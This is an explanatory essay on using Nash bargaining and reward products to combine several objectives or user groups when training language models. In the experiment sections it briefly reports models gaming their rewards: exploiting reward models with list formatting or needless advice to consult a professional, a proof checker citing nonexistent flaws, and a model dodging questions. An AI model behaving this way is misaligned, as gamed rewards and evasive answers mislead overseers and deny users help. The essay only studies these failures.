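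### What each party would do with its own share

Economists often take d from a *non-cooperative equilibrium*, in which each party does what is best for itself given what the others do. Write sᵢ for party i's action. Then

dᵢ = uᵢ(s₁*, …, sₙ*), where no party can raise its own reward by changing only its own s*.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) uses a baseline of this kind for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Here d is the outcome if the person divides their resources among the theories in proportion to their credence in each, and spends each share as that theory recommends. This baseline is appealing partly because many people already split their donations this way.

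They give the example of Jane, who is equally torn between a theory that favours more births and a theory that opposes them. Money for a fertility charity is worth 10 to the first theory and −10 to the second, and money for a contraception charity is worth the reverse. Malaria nets are worth 3 to both. If each theory spends half the money on its favourite, the effects cancel and d is (0, 0). Let f, c and m be the shares of the money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria. The Nash product is

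(10f − 10c + 3m)(−10f + 10c + 3m) = 9m² − 100(f − c)²,

which is largest when all the money goes to malaria nets.

Applying this to a language model requires deciding what each reward controls. Binois and colleagues raise this objection to using an equilibrium in engineering, where somebody has to divide the design variables among the objectives before bargaining. A neural network's parameters aren't divided into some for safety and others for helpfulness. Developers could instead divide the prompts among the rewards, and use the policy that maximizes each reward to answer its share. But expected rewards are averages over prompts, so this gives exactly the same d as the random dictator.

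The two differ when the parties' actions interact. In another of Kaczmarek and colleagues' examples, a flood threatens giraffes in one mineshaft and canaries in another, and two theories disagree about which shaft to block with bricks. Blocking one shaft at random would give the theories expected values of 15 and 7.5. If the bricks were divided between the shafts, all the animals would die, which both theories value at 0.

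#### An equilibrium that falls apart

Equilibrium baselines have another weakness when there are three or more parties. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, found it while studying cooperation between agents too far apart to communicate. The universe may be large enough to contain many agents who reason much as we do but have different values. If one of them decides to compromise, that is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are compromising too. All of them might then gain if each pursued a mixture of everyone's values. They never negotiate, so nobody can observe what would happen if negotiation failed. A natural choice for d is the equilibrium in which every agent serves only its own values.

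In one of Treutlein's examples, three agents get 5, 5 and 15 in equilibrium. With that equilibrium as the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution gives them 6, 6 and 17. But the first two could leave the third with 5 and get 8 each by cooperating only with each other, so they have no reason to accept 6. Treutlein shows that no outcome that gives all three agents at least their equilibrium payoffs is safe from this kind of defection. The third agent gets 15 in equilibrium only because the other two don't cooperate.

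Treutlein therefore suggests a lower baseline, which is the most an agent can get if the others form the compromises that are worst for it. This moves d to (5, 5, 5) and the Nash solution to (7, 7, 11). The lower baseline is meant to guarantee stability, but it doesn't in this example because the first two agents can still get 8 each on their own.

### Threats

In his first paper, Nash took d as given. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to cases where the parties can make threats. Each side commits to an action tᵢ that it will carry out if talks fail, and

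d = ( u₁(t₁, t₂), u₂(t₁, t₂) ).

Each side chooses the threat that will get it the best settlement, knowing that the Nash solution depends on d. At the *threat point*, neither side could get a better settlement by switching to a different threat. Nash again justified this with axioms. According to Treutlein, one of these axioms requires that a player never benefit from losing some of its options.

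In a two-player game that Treutlein analyses, the equilibrium is (3, 3), and the Nash bargaining solution with that equilibrium as the disagreement point d is (4, 4). But the second player can threaten an action that would lead to (−3, 2), lowering its own payoff by one point and the first player's by six. If d is this threat outcome instead, the players gain 5.5 and 2.75 over d and end up at (2.5, 4.75). The first player then gets less than the 3 it would have had without bargaining.

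The rule gives absurd results when applied to objectives. Suppose helpfulness and safety each control half of the prompts, and we add a policy that writes dangerous nonsense and scores (0, −10). The best threat on behalf of helpfulness is to use that policy on its half of the prompts. With C on the other half, d is (0.5, −1). Helpfulness in the Nash solution with mixing then rises from 5.75 to 7.25, while safety falls from 5.15 to about 4.1. A developer has no reason to make the model less safe because of a policy that nobody wants to run.

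Threats are harder to dismiss with distant agents. Treutlein gives two reasons to ignore threats even in ordinary bargaining: people often can't credibly commit to actions that would hurt themselves, and rational agents should arguably refuse to give in to coercion. Threats should matter even less to agents who never communicate, since they can't make explicit threats. But Treutlein also proves that the compromise based on the threat point is a *dependency equilibrium*, meaning that there are consistent beliefs under which each agent's action is the best one, given what that action indicates about the others. This notion of equilibrium alone therefore can't rule threats out, and Treutlein leaves the choice of d as an open problem.

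### When no policy improves on d for everyone

When d already lies on the Pareto frontier, the Nash solution stays at d, as it did with the coin toss between D and C. If d is the reference policy, applying the rule would then mean no training. This could easily happen after several rounds of training on the same rewards, or when the drift penalty keeps the policy so close to the reference policy that no party can gain without another losing.

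A d above the frontier, such as (7, 4.5), is worse, because it leaves no policy eligible. This can happen if developers enter d by hand, but not if d is the expected reward of a policy they could use. Binois and colleagues suggest using the lowest acceptable level of each objective as d, which lets a user favour an objective by setting a high minimum for it. They point to interactive methods in which the user revises the minimums if they are incompatible.

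In a third case, some parties can gain and others can't. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine George, who could spend his savings on a car or on malaria nets. One moral theory requires him to donate, and the other permits both options and ranks them equally. The second theory's gain is zero whatever George does, so the product of the gains is zero for every option and can't be used to choose between them. Treutlein's version of the rule drops any party that can't gain and multiplies the gains of the others, while still requiring that no party fall below d. For George, this would mean donating everything. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree because, on their approach, the permissive theory owns a share of the money and has no reason to give it up.

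Even when improvements exist, training can fail to start. If d is the reference policy's reward and training starts from that policy, every gain is zero at the first step. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and with two or more parties the product's gradient is zero, so it gives training no direction. A developer can avoid this by lowering each dᵢ slightly. The amount should be a fraction of something in the same unit, such as the spread of that reward across the reference policy's responses, because a fixed amount would make the result depend on the reward's units again.

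### Does the baseline reward those who are already strong?

In 1955 the philosopher Richard Braithwaite used bargaining theory to advise two neighbours, a pianist and a trumpeter, who could hear each other play. He gave the trumpeter 27 evenings for every 16 of the pianist's. The trumpeter had the stronger threat because he preferred both of them playing at once to silence, and the pianist didn't. John Rawls objected that dividing things by people's power to threaten is not just, and that the theory lacked a morally acceptable starting point. Amartya Sen made a similar point in 1970, that bargaining theory may correctly predict that unemployed workers who will starve without a contract will accept terrible wages, but this doesn't make the deal a good one.

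A status quo can have the same effect without any threats. Suppose the 14 points at the start of this section are rewards for two groups of users, and the current model gives them 8 and 2 because most of its training data came from the first group. With (8, 2) as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is (10, 4). The second group's reward doubles, but the gap between the groups is still six points.

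The usual reply is that d can instead be an impartial baseline, such as Kaneko and Nakamura's bad outcome for everyone or equal control over the decision. Rawls's complaint about the starting point doesn't rule out this reply. But the moral conclusions then depend mostly on the choice of baseline, and Nash's axioms can't guide that choice because they take d as given. Similarly, Kaczmarek and colleagues start from the premise that each theory is entitled to resources in proportion to credence, and the bargaining provides no argument for that premise.

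A developer may still want to promise that no group will be worse off than it is today, and can do so without measuring gains from today's model. The developer can exclude every policy that leaves a group below its current level, then choose the remaining policy with the largest product of gains over an impartial baseline. With current levels of 8 and 2 and a baseline of (0, 0), this gives (8, 6), so the first group stays at 8 and the second rises from 2 to 6.

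The objection applies to groups of people but not to objectives, because a low baseline can be unfair to a group but not to an objective such as helpfulness. For objectives, the only issue is whether the developer wants to carry forward the reference policy's balance between them.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found no uniquely compelling disagreement point d for moral theories. In the published version of their paper, they drop their earlier verdict against bargaining and say it is an open question whether bargaining is better than one version of maximising expected value.

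### Zero points in the Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published a geometric mean with openly chosen zero points since 2010. Its Human Development Index ranks countries by health, education and income. UNDP's *HDR25 Technical Notes* (2025) give the formula

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3),

where each factor is an index between 0 and 1. UNDP calculates the health index from a minimum and a maximum, which it calls goalposts:

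health = (life expectancy − 20) / (85 − 20).

The income index has the same form but uses logarithms, on the grounds that each extra dollar expands people's capabilities by less than the last. According to Our World in Data's *Human Development Index*, its goalposts are $100 and $75,000 per person. The lower goalposts serve as d. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2020 technical notes* (2020) describe them as "the natural zeros" and the upper ones as "aspirational targets".

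The upper goalpost for health appears only in the denominator, so changing it multiplies every country's health index by the same number and leaves the ranking alone. The lower goalpost enters by subtraction and can change the ranking. UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025) lists Brunei and Kazakhstan as tied at 0.837. Brunei has an average income of $75,827 against Kazakhstan's $30,989, but its adults have 9.3 years of schooling against 12.5. Recalculating both scores from the rounded figures in that table gives:

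| Goalposts | Brunei | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.838 | 0.836 |
| Highest life expectancy 100 instead of 85 | 0.782 | 0.780 |
| Lowest income $10 instead of $100 | 0.838 | **0.847** |
| Lowest income $1,000 instead of $100 | **0.838** | 0.812 |

The new maximum for life expectancy lowers both scores by the same percentage. One of the new minimums for income puts Kazakhstan clearly ahead and the other puts Brunei clearly ahead, although the data for both countries are the same.

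The rule that upper goalposts cancel has two exceptions in the index. First, UNDP treats incomes above $75,000 as exactly $75,000, so raising that maximum would help Brunei slightly relative to poorer countries. Second, the education index is an ordinary average of the schooling that adults have had and the schooling that children can expect, with maximums of 15 and 18 years, and each maximum sets the weight of its measure in that average. Raising only the maximum for adults would hurt Kazakhstan more than Brunei, because adult schooling makes up more of Kazakhstan's education score.

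## What happens when rewards are multiplied for each single response?

The Nash products in the earlier sections multiply each party's average gain under a policy. Many training systems instead multiply each response's scores together, then train the policy to raise the average of these products. The two methods can give very different results.

Suppose a policy scores (1, 0) on half of its responses and (0, 1) on the other half, with the disagreement point d at (0, 0). Each reward averages 0.5, so the product of the expected rewards is 0.25. But the product is 0 for every response, so the expected product is 0. A policy that scores (0.4, 0.4) every time gets 0.16 on both measures, so it ranks below the first policy if we multiply the averages and above it if we average the products.

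With two rewards, the gap between the two measures is the covariance:

E[r₁r₂] = E[r₁] × E[r₂] + Cov(r₁, r₂).

The covariance is negative when responses that score high on one reward tend to score low on the other, and here it is −0.25. Averaging the products therefore favours policies whose individual responses score high on both rewards.

Multiplying rewards for each response also gives no advantage to mixing policies, because a mixture's expected product is the average of its policies' products and so can't exceed the highest of them. With the random dictator's lottery as d, the Nash solution was a coin toss between policy D, at (30, 0), and policy C, at (1, 8). If each policy scores the same on every response, the coin toss has an expected product of (0 + 8)/2 = 4, far below policy B's 30.

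Taking a root or logarithm of the product can also change how policies rank. Ahmed and Ghasemi (2026) multiply averages in *Multi-User Dueling Bandits*, and point out that the product and its root then rank policies identically. The rankings can differ when the product or root is computed for each response and then averaged. For example, a steady policy might always score (4, 4), while an erratic one scores (7, 7) half the time and (0, 0) otherwise. The erratic policy has the higher average product, 24.5 against 16, but the lower average square root (the geometric mean), 3.5 against 4. Its average logarithm is minus infinity.

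All three versions rank policies in a scale-invariant way, but rescaling a reward can still change training when there is a drift penalty. Tripling one reward triples every product, which has the same effect as cutting the penalty to a third. With logarithms, tripling a reward adds log 3 to the score of every response, which leaves training unchanged even with the penalty.

### Which order suits which problem

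Whether alternating between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is a bad policy depends on what the numbers stand for. Ahmed and Ghasemi give the example of background music in a shared workplace. If two colleagues can't stand each other's favourite genre, alternating between the genres is a reasonable compromise. Multiplying the averages gives this policy a positive score, while averaging the daily products gives it zero, the same as music they both hate. If the numbers are helpfulness and safety, the same policy gives dangerous answers half the time and useless ones the other half, and the useless answers don't undo the harm.

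Multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains agents on several rewards at once, has names for the two orders of averaging and combining rewards. *Scalarised expected returns* (SER) averages each reward and then combines the averages. *Expected scalarised returns* (ESR) combines the rewards of each run and then averages the results. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) illustrate SER with a company that processes large numbers of videos a day and cares about its average power use and speed, and ESR with a patient who will undergo a treatment only once and gets no benefit from a good average over other patients. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) makes the same distinction between repeated and single use.

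A third option is to combine the rewards at every step within a run. Mertens and colleagues argue that a single problem can require all three options. An employer who assigns workers to tasks with toxic substances has to monitor the dose on a single day, the total over a month and the average over years. They say existing methods optimise for only one of these at a time.

The names SER and ESR are easy to mix up. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) cites *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* as using SER, but the cited paper explicitly chooses the expected welfare of each run, which is ESR. It does so because a policy can look fair on average while being unfair in every run, as in the (1, 0) and (0, 1) case.

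This choice changes what a good policy has to remember. In a two-person version of one of the paper's examples, chance gives one of two users a point, and the agent then gives a point to either user. An agent that remembers who got the first point can always finish at (1, 1), while one that forgets finishes at (2, 0) or (0, 2) half the time, so its expected geometric mean is only 0.5. Multiplying the averages would give both agents the same score if the forgetful one chooses at random, because each user would still get one point on average.

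Multiplying rewards for each response also makes the problem harder to solve. Maximising the Nash welfare of the *expected* rewards has an efficient solution, at least in small environments. But the paper proves that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best expected Nash welfare (unless P = NP), because dividing indivisible goods fairly is a special case of the problem. The paper's own algorithm is therefore not guaranteed to find the best policy, but it did better than weighted sums in two simulated worlds. In one of them, an agent gathers gold, gems and swords. Raising the reward for swords to 50 made the weighted-sum agent pursue swords and ignore gems, while the Nash agent went on gathering much the same mixture.

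For a language model that gives one answer to one prompt, multiplying the scores of each response is instead easier than multiplying the average scores. The product of a response's scores is a single number, so ordinary reinforcement learning can use it directly. Multiplying the averages requires weights that depend on the policy's current averages and change as it trains. The convenience of per-response products probably explains much of their popularity.

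### Multiplying the chances of beating a reference

An influential version came from Wang and colleagues in 2024. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response, whose reward is r_ref. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance of that is σ(r − r_ref). They replace each reward with the logarithm of this chance and add the results:

u = log σ(r₁ − r₁_ref) + log σ(r₂ − r₂_ref).

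This makes u the log of the probability that the response is good on both counts, provided the judgements of the two qualities are independent for a given prompt and response.

The two responses in the earlier example had equal summed rewards. Multiplying gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the response with a 90% chance on both qualities and 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45 for the one with chances of 45% and 99%, so training favours the balanced response. The transformation also gives the model less incentive to pursue tiny gains. If two responses have 99% and 99.9% chances of beating the reference, and the drift penalty has strength one, training on raw rewards multiplies the odds of the better response by about 10, while training on transformed rewards multiplies them by about 1.01. A reward model probably can't distinguish two such responses reliably.

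The reference acts as a disagreement point. For harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used stock refusals like "I can't answer that". A refusal is no standard for helpfulness, so for that reward they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the model before reward training and took the 85th percentile of their rewards. When they combined the two rewards, they used lower references: the median for both when picking the best of several samples, and the 75th percentile for helpfulness in reinforcement learning. These settings replace the weights of a sum. A lower reference makes a reward level off sooner, so training concentrates on the other one.

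They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on public data about helpfulness and harmlessness, and counted a response as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities. Training with the transformed rewards produced more wins than training with the best of nine weighted sums. This was true even when the model had barely moved from its starting point and had little chance to exploit the reward models, so the gain there probably comes from requiring both qualities at once. The gap widened when a weaker drift penalty let the model move further, because the raw rewards led it to exploit the reward models. When trained on a single raw reward, for example, it learned to format answers as lists or tell users to consult a professional.

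The measure of success favors the method over a weighted sum, though, because beating a reference on both counts is nearly what the transformed reward is designed to encourage, while a weighted sum has a different objective.

Subtracting r_ref removes the arbitrary constant from each prompt, and the experiments suggest that this matters. Applying the log-sigmoid to helpfulness scores with the reference fixed at zero gave worse results than the raw rewards. But the method isn't scale invariant, even though r_ref is in the same units as the reward. Here are two responses, scored relative to their references:

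| Response | Helpfulness, safety | Chance of beating both | After tripling helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 2, −1 | 0.88 × 0.27 = 0.24 | 1.00 × 0.27 = **0.27** |
| Even | 0, 0 | 0.50 × 0.50 = **0.25** | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 |

The reason is the shape of the curve log σ(z). Far below the reference, log σ(z) is almost equal to z (−5.007 at z = −5), so adding the logarithms is nearly the same as adding the raw rewards, and the result again depends on their units. Far above the reference, the curve is almost flat (−0.007 at z = 5), so further gains add almost nothing. Changing the unit moves responses along this curve.

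Tripling a Bradley–Terry score would give the wrong odds of winning, which is a fair objection if the score is used to predict choices. But those odds partly reflect how consistent the annotators were, not how much safety matters.

### Products in recent systems

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies two scores. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two reward models that score each response to a safety-related prompt between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for compliance with OpenAI's content policy (s). The reward is h × s. A response that severely violates the policy has s = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A bare refusal gets a low reward because h is low. The model can still get a high reward on a dangerous request by offering safe alternatives, because these also count towards h.

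The comparison models were trained to either comply or refuse. In a controlled experiment where only the safety training differed, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. GPT-5 also made milder mistakes than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. On biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

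None of these tests compares the product with a sum. The new method also changed the fine-tuning examples and began to reward safe alternatives, and either change could account for much of the improvement. A product also enforces the safety rules less strictly than Yuan and colleagues intend, since their stated aim is to maximise helpfulness while strictly keeping to those rules. A fully helpful response with a borderline safety score of 0.5 earns 0.5, while a perfectly safe one with a helpfulness score of 0.4 earns 0.4. Squaring the safety score would reverse that ranking, because the first response would then earn 0.25 and the second would still earn 0.4.

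The scores in this system have a deliberately chosen zero, because the content policy determines what counts as a severe violation. Multiplying them therefore makes more sense than multiplying raw Bradley–Terry scores, whose zero is an arbitrary result of fitting.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), products serve as gates. One model checks mathematical proofs, and its reward is

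format × accuracy of the score it gives × quality of the faults it lists.

Without the last factor, the checker could get the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade while citing flaws that don't exist. Adding the factor raised the average quality of its analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed just as accurate.

The model that *writes* proofs gets a mixture of the two rules. It has to assess its own proof, and its reward is

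format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score).

A model that fails to prove a theorem but honestly reports the failure can still get a reward of 0.24. If Shao and colleagues had multiplied the proof score by the honesty score, every failed proof would get a reward of zero, and admitting mistakes would not increase it.

Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *C-MORAL*, use a geometric mean to train language models that edit molecules for drug design. Each task asks for better values on some properties while others stay within a narrow band. They turn a property's value v into a score

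s = σ(α(v − T)),

where T is the target and the steepness α is inversely proportional to the improvement required. Hitting the target exactly always scores 0.5. For a property that should stay put, they multiply two such curves, so the score is high only inside the band. The reward is the geometric mean of all the scores.

They tested the pieces on a model with seven billion parameters. Success means improving the target properties while keeping the others stable:

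| Training | Success rate | Similarity to original molecule |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 33.7% | 0.58 |
| Arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 0.35 |
| Geometric mean | 39.7% | 0.58 |
| Geometric mean of shaped scores | **48.9%** | **0.59** |

On unfamiliar combinations of properties, the full method raised success from 24.4% to 39.5%.

This is the clearest evidence here for a product over a sum, but the table lacks a row for the arithmetic mean of shaped scores. Shaping alone removes the units, because if a property's scale triples, the target and the required improvement triple too, and s doesn't change. The arithmetic mean may have failed partly because it added properties on very different scales, which shaping would have fixed.

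Gao and colleagues give two reasons for the result. The sounder one is that a geometric mean behaves somewhat like a minimum, so one bad score pulls down the whole reward. They also argue that an arithmetic mean always drives the model to an extreme, where one property is excellent and another terrible. This is true when the frontier curves inwards, but when it bulges outwards, as a quarter circle does, an equally weighted sum picks the middle.

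In an earlier experiment, Williams (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, trained separate preference models for a dozen principles, such as factuality and low toxicity, and combined them in seven ways, including a weighted sum, the minimum and the geometric mean. All seven beat a single preference model, but when the language model being trained was small, the differences between the rules were indistinguishable from noise. Some of the principles were fairly strongly correlated, and when scores rise and fall together, most reasonable rules favour the same responses.

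(The similarly named *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) is about something else. It takes a geometric mean over the tokens of a response, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time, to stabilise training on a single reward.)

### Zeros, negative scores and very small scores

A veto is useful when a response is dangerous, but it can also prevent learning. GRPO compares the responses in a group, so if every response scores zero on at least one reward, all the products are zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even if one response failed a single test and another failed all of them.

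One remedy is to keep every factor above zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), which rewards good reasoning, multiplies four penalties of the form 1 − λr, where r is the share of steps with a particular fault and λ is less than 1. With λ at 0.5, a fault in every step would only halve the reward. The drawback is that no fault can rule out a response. Scale invariance isn't a concern here, because a share of steps has no arbitrary unit.

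With learned rewards, developers usually add a small constant λ before taking the logarithm, as *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* does with log(R + λ). This makes the rewards' units matter again unless developers tie λ to each reward's spread, but the effect is slight if typical rewards are much larger than λ.

Negative scores cause a worse error. Training would reinforce a response that scores (−2, −3) as much as one that scores (2, 3), since both products are 6. This comes up whenever developers centre rewards on their average, since some scores then have to be negative. Developers can avoid it in several ways:

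- Replacing negative scores with zero preserves scale invariance, but brings back the problem with zeros.
- Exponentiating each score makes it positive, but e^(r₁) × e^(r₂) = e^(r₁ + r₂), which ranks responses exactly as the sum does, units and all.
- A soft version of the minimum works with negative numbers. Gao and colleagues use one in a second variant of their method, after dividing each property's scores by their spread within the group. That makes the result independent of units, though it now depends on which other responses are in the group. This variant reached a success rate of 47.0%, close to the geometric mean's 48.9%.

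Very small positive scores are a problem for logarithms because the slope of log r is 1/r, which is 100 at r = 0.01 and 10,000 at r = 0.0001. A reward model's error that moves a score from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore lowers the logarithm as much as a real fall from 1 to 0.01, and a few such errors can dominate an update. The geometric mean is less sensitive to small scores. Gao and colleagues give its slope in reward j as R/(N rⱼ), where R is the geometric mean of N rewards. If two rewards are 0.0001 and 1, the slope in the smaller one is 50. With two rewards, the plain product's slope in one is equal to the other, so it doesn't grow as a score approaches zero, but it is close to zero when both scores are low.

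Capping the slope solves this but gives up scale invariance. The slope of Wang and colleagues' log-sigmoid never exceeds 1. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithm above a threshold and a straight line below it. With the paper's settings, a harmlessness score r becomes log(r + 1) if r is positive and 2r otherwise. Both the threshold and the added 1 are fixed amounts of reward, so changing the unit of reward changes the shape of the curve relative to the scores.

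They applied this only to the harmlessness reward, then added the unchanged helpfulness reward. Excluding ties, a judge model preferred the resulting two-billion-parameter model to one trained on the plain sum in 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons. But the logarithm contributed little. Removing it while keeping the steeper line lowered harmlessness slightly and raised helpfulness slightly. Removing the steeper line while keeping the logarithm lowered helpfulness sharply, because the model began to dodge questions. They also tuned their own settings but gave both rewards a weight of one in the plain sum, so a sum with a well-chosen safety weight might have come closer to their results.

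## How has Nash welfare been used to serve several groups with one model?

When the parties are groups of people, developers have to keep the groups' feedback apart, because pooling it can hide a good compromise. Zhong and colleagues give an example with three responses and two groups of equal size, whose true rewards are:

| Response | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.5 |
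| Z | 0 | 1 |

Suppose annotators from both groups compare these responses and nobody records who belongs to which group. The first group prefers X to Y exactly as often as the second prefers Y to X, so in the pooled data every response wins half its comparisons. A single reward model would score all three equally, and chance variation in the data would decide which one the policy learns to favour. With a separate reward for each group, Y has a Nash product of 0.25 and X and Z have 0. The sum still can't separate them, because each row adds up to 1. (If the rule multiplies averages, tossing a coin between X and Z ties with Y.)

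### One reward for each group

Zhong and colleagues assume that developers know which group each comparison came from. They describe each response with d numbers, called features, and model a group's reward as a weighted sum of those features. Each group's d weights are a blend of r shared patterns, with r much smaller than d. One pattern might be a taste for short answers and another a taste for formal ones, and the groups would differ in how much they care about each.

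The method has three steps:

1. Fit all the groups' rewards together, using the Bradley–Terry formula, so that every group's comparisons help to find the shared patterns.
2. Draw a *confidence set* around each group's fitted reward, containing all the rewards that the data can't rule out. The set is narrow where the comparisons cover the features well and wide where they don't.
3. Give each policy the lowest Nash welfare that any rewards in these sets would assign to it, and choose the policy for which this worst case is best.

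The 2026 revision of the paper defines Nash welfare as the M-th root of the product of the M groups' expected rewards. Suppose one policy has estimated rewards of 6 and 5 for two groups, each uncertain by 1 point, and another has estimates of 7, uncertain by 4 points, and 5, uncertain by 1 point. The second policy has the higher Nash welfare on the estimates, 5.9 against 5.5. But the method chooses the first policy because its worst case is better, √(5 × 4) = 4.5 against √(3 × 4) = 3.5.

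This caution limits how far the chosen policy's true Nash welfare can fall below the best policy's. If the true rewards lie in the confidence sets, no policy's worst-case score exceeds its true welfare. The chosen policy has the highest worst-case score, so its true welfare is at least the best policy's worst-case score. The shortfall is therefore at most the gap between the best policy's true welfare and its worst-case score, which shrinks as the data improve.

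### What the error bound depends on

With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's Nash welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

C* × √( (r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n ).

Here n is the number of comparisons per group, so halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. The first term under the root, r², comes from estimating how a group blends the patterns that all M groups share, and the second comes from estimating those patterns. The third accounts for the chance that any group's comparisons are unrepresentative. The factor C* is large if annotators rarely saw responses like those the best policy would give.

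Learning each reward separately would replace the whole bracket with d, so sharing improves the bound only if there are enough groups. With 1,000 features and five shared patterns, the first two terms add up to about 200 for 1,000 groups, well below d, but about 17,000 for ten groups. Ignoring constants, sharing gives a lower bound only above roughly 180 groups. Sharing may well help with fewer groups in practice, since the bound is an upper limit on the error, but the theory gives little reason to expect a benefit for a developer with three or four. The theorem also requires each group to supply many more than d comparisons.

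The proof also requires every group's expected reward under the best policy to be at least some positive number r₀, a condition specific to the product. The constant in front of the bound grows as r₀ shrinks, because small rewards make a geometric mean very sensitive to error. Suppose two groups have estimated rewards of 10 and 0.1, so the geometric mean is 1. If the second reward is really 0.4, the geometric mean is 2. The error of 0.3 changes the Nash welfare by a factor of two, but it changes the ordinary average only from 5.05 to 5.2.

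Zhong and colleagues prove similar bounds for the sum and the minimum, so a developer could choose among the rules on other grounds. They also consider cyclic preferences, which no reward can represent. For these, they replace Nash welfare with an average of the groups' preference probabilities and look for a randomised policy that does at least as well as any other in head-to-head comparisons. In one simulation of this case, two groups compared three responses, and the second group supplied twice as many comparisons. The method's shortfall fell towards zero as data accumulated, while pooling the comparisons left a gap that more data didn't close. They did not train a language model, and they describe their experiments as stylised.

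### How the zero changed between versions

In the first version of their paper, from March 2024, Zhong and colleagues set each group's zero point at its lowest reward for any response to the prompt, and offered a reference policy as an alternative baseline. In the 2026 revision, they instead added one fixed constant to every reward, and acknowledged that different constants may select different policies. They also changed the objective from an average of products to a product of averages.

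| | March 2024 | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for each group | Its lowest reward on that prompt | Set by one constant for all groups |
| Objective | Average over prompts of the product of gains | Root of the product of average rewards |
| Arbitrary constants in the rewards | Cancel out | Can change the choice |
| Units of the rewards | Have no effect | Can change the choice |
| Efficiency guarantee | For each prompt | For averages over prompts |
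| Responses the data must cover | The best policy's and each group's worst | The best policy's |

The revision gives up both kinds of independence that made Nash bargaining attractive, but it requires less of the data. Measuring gains from a group's worst response requires knowing how bad that response is, and annotators seldom compare the worst responses a model could write. In the first version, C* therefore had to cover those responses as well. The revision still describes, in its appendix, a bargaining version with a separate zero for each group, but its guarantees are for the version with the constant.

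The constant added to the rewards affects how good the guarantee is, because the hidden factor in the bound grows with the ratio of the largest reward to the smallest. With rewards of 10 and 0.1, that ratio is 100. Adding 10 to both cuts it to about 2. Raising the constant therefore tightens the bound, but a large constant also makes maximizing the product nearly the same as maximizing the sum.

Multiplying average rewards lets answers that favour one group on some prompts be balanced by answers that favour another group on other prompts. The revision could therefore favour rural users on farming questions and urban users on transport questions, while the first version would tend to favour an even-handed answer to each question.

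The change of objective also weakens the efficiency guarantee. In the first version, no other response to a given prompt could raise one group's gain by more than a small percentage without lowering another's. In the revision, the guarantee applies only to average rewards across prompts. A policy that gave both groups nothing on a topic that makes up 1% of prompts might lower each group's average by only about 1%, so an approximate guarantee could easily allow it.

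The first version's bound also had an extra factor of M because the errors of all M groups add up in a product. The revision takes the M-th root of that product, which averages the errors and removes the factor without making the method learn faster.

A month after that first version, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) published *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. Their method allows more flexible shared patterns and can group users into clusters when they give too little feedback to support individual rewards. To get a single model, they combine the rewards with a family of rules that follow from six axioms of social choice theory. Zhong and colleagues derive the isoelastic family of sum, product and minimum in the same way. However, Park and colleagues let rewards be negative, so anyone using the product would first have to make them positive.

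### Consensus statements and the core

Probabilities can serve as utilities that already have a zero. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, use them to write statements that reflect several people's opinions on an issue. They prompt a language model with each person's written opinion. The person's utility for a statement is then the probability that this model would write exactly that statement. Since models write one token at a time, the utility is the product of the probabilities of successive tokens:

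uᵢ(statement) = πᵢ(first token) × πᵢ(second token, given the first) × …

A utility of zero means that the person's model would never write the statement. No utility can be negative, and nobody has to choose a baseline.

The method builds a tree of possible statements, with a base model proposing a few likely tokens at each point. It then finds the lottery over complete statements with the largest product of expected utilities. Taking logarithms makes this a convex problem, which standard software can solve. Finally, the method writes a statement one token at a time, picking each token with probability equal to the share of the remaining probability that belongs to statements continuing with that token. This reproduces the lottery exactly.

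This lottery is in the *core*, a notion of fairness from cooperative game theory. Suppose any coalition could take its proportional share of the probability, so that two people out of three could take two-thirds, and distribute it among any statements it liked. The rest of the probability would be worth nothing to the coalition. A lottery is in the core if no coalition could make at least one of its members better off this way without making any of them worse off.

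Suppose there are two statements and three people. Two of the people value the first statement at 1 and the second at 0, and the third person values them the other way around. Maximizing the sum of their values always selects the first statement, which gives the third person 0. That person could get 1/3 by taking a third of the probability and putting it on the second statement, so this outcome is not in the core. If p is the probability of the first statement, the Nash product is p × p × (1 − p), which is largest at p = 2/3. The third person then gets 1/3 and would gain nothing by taking their share.

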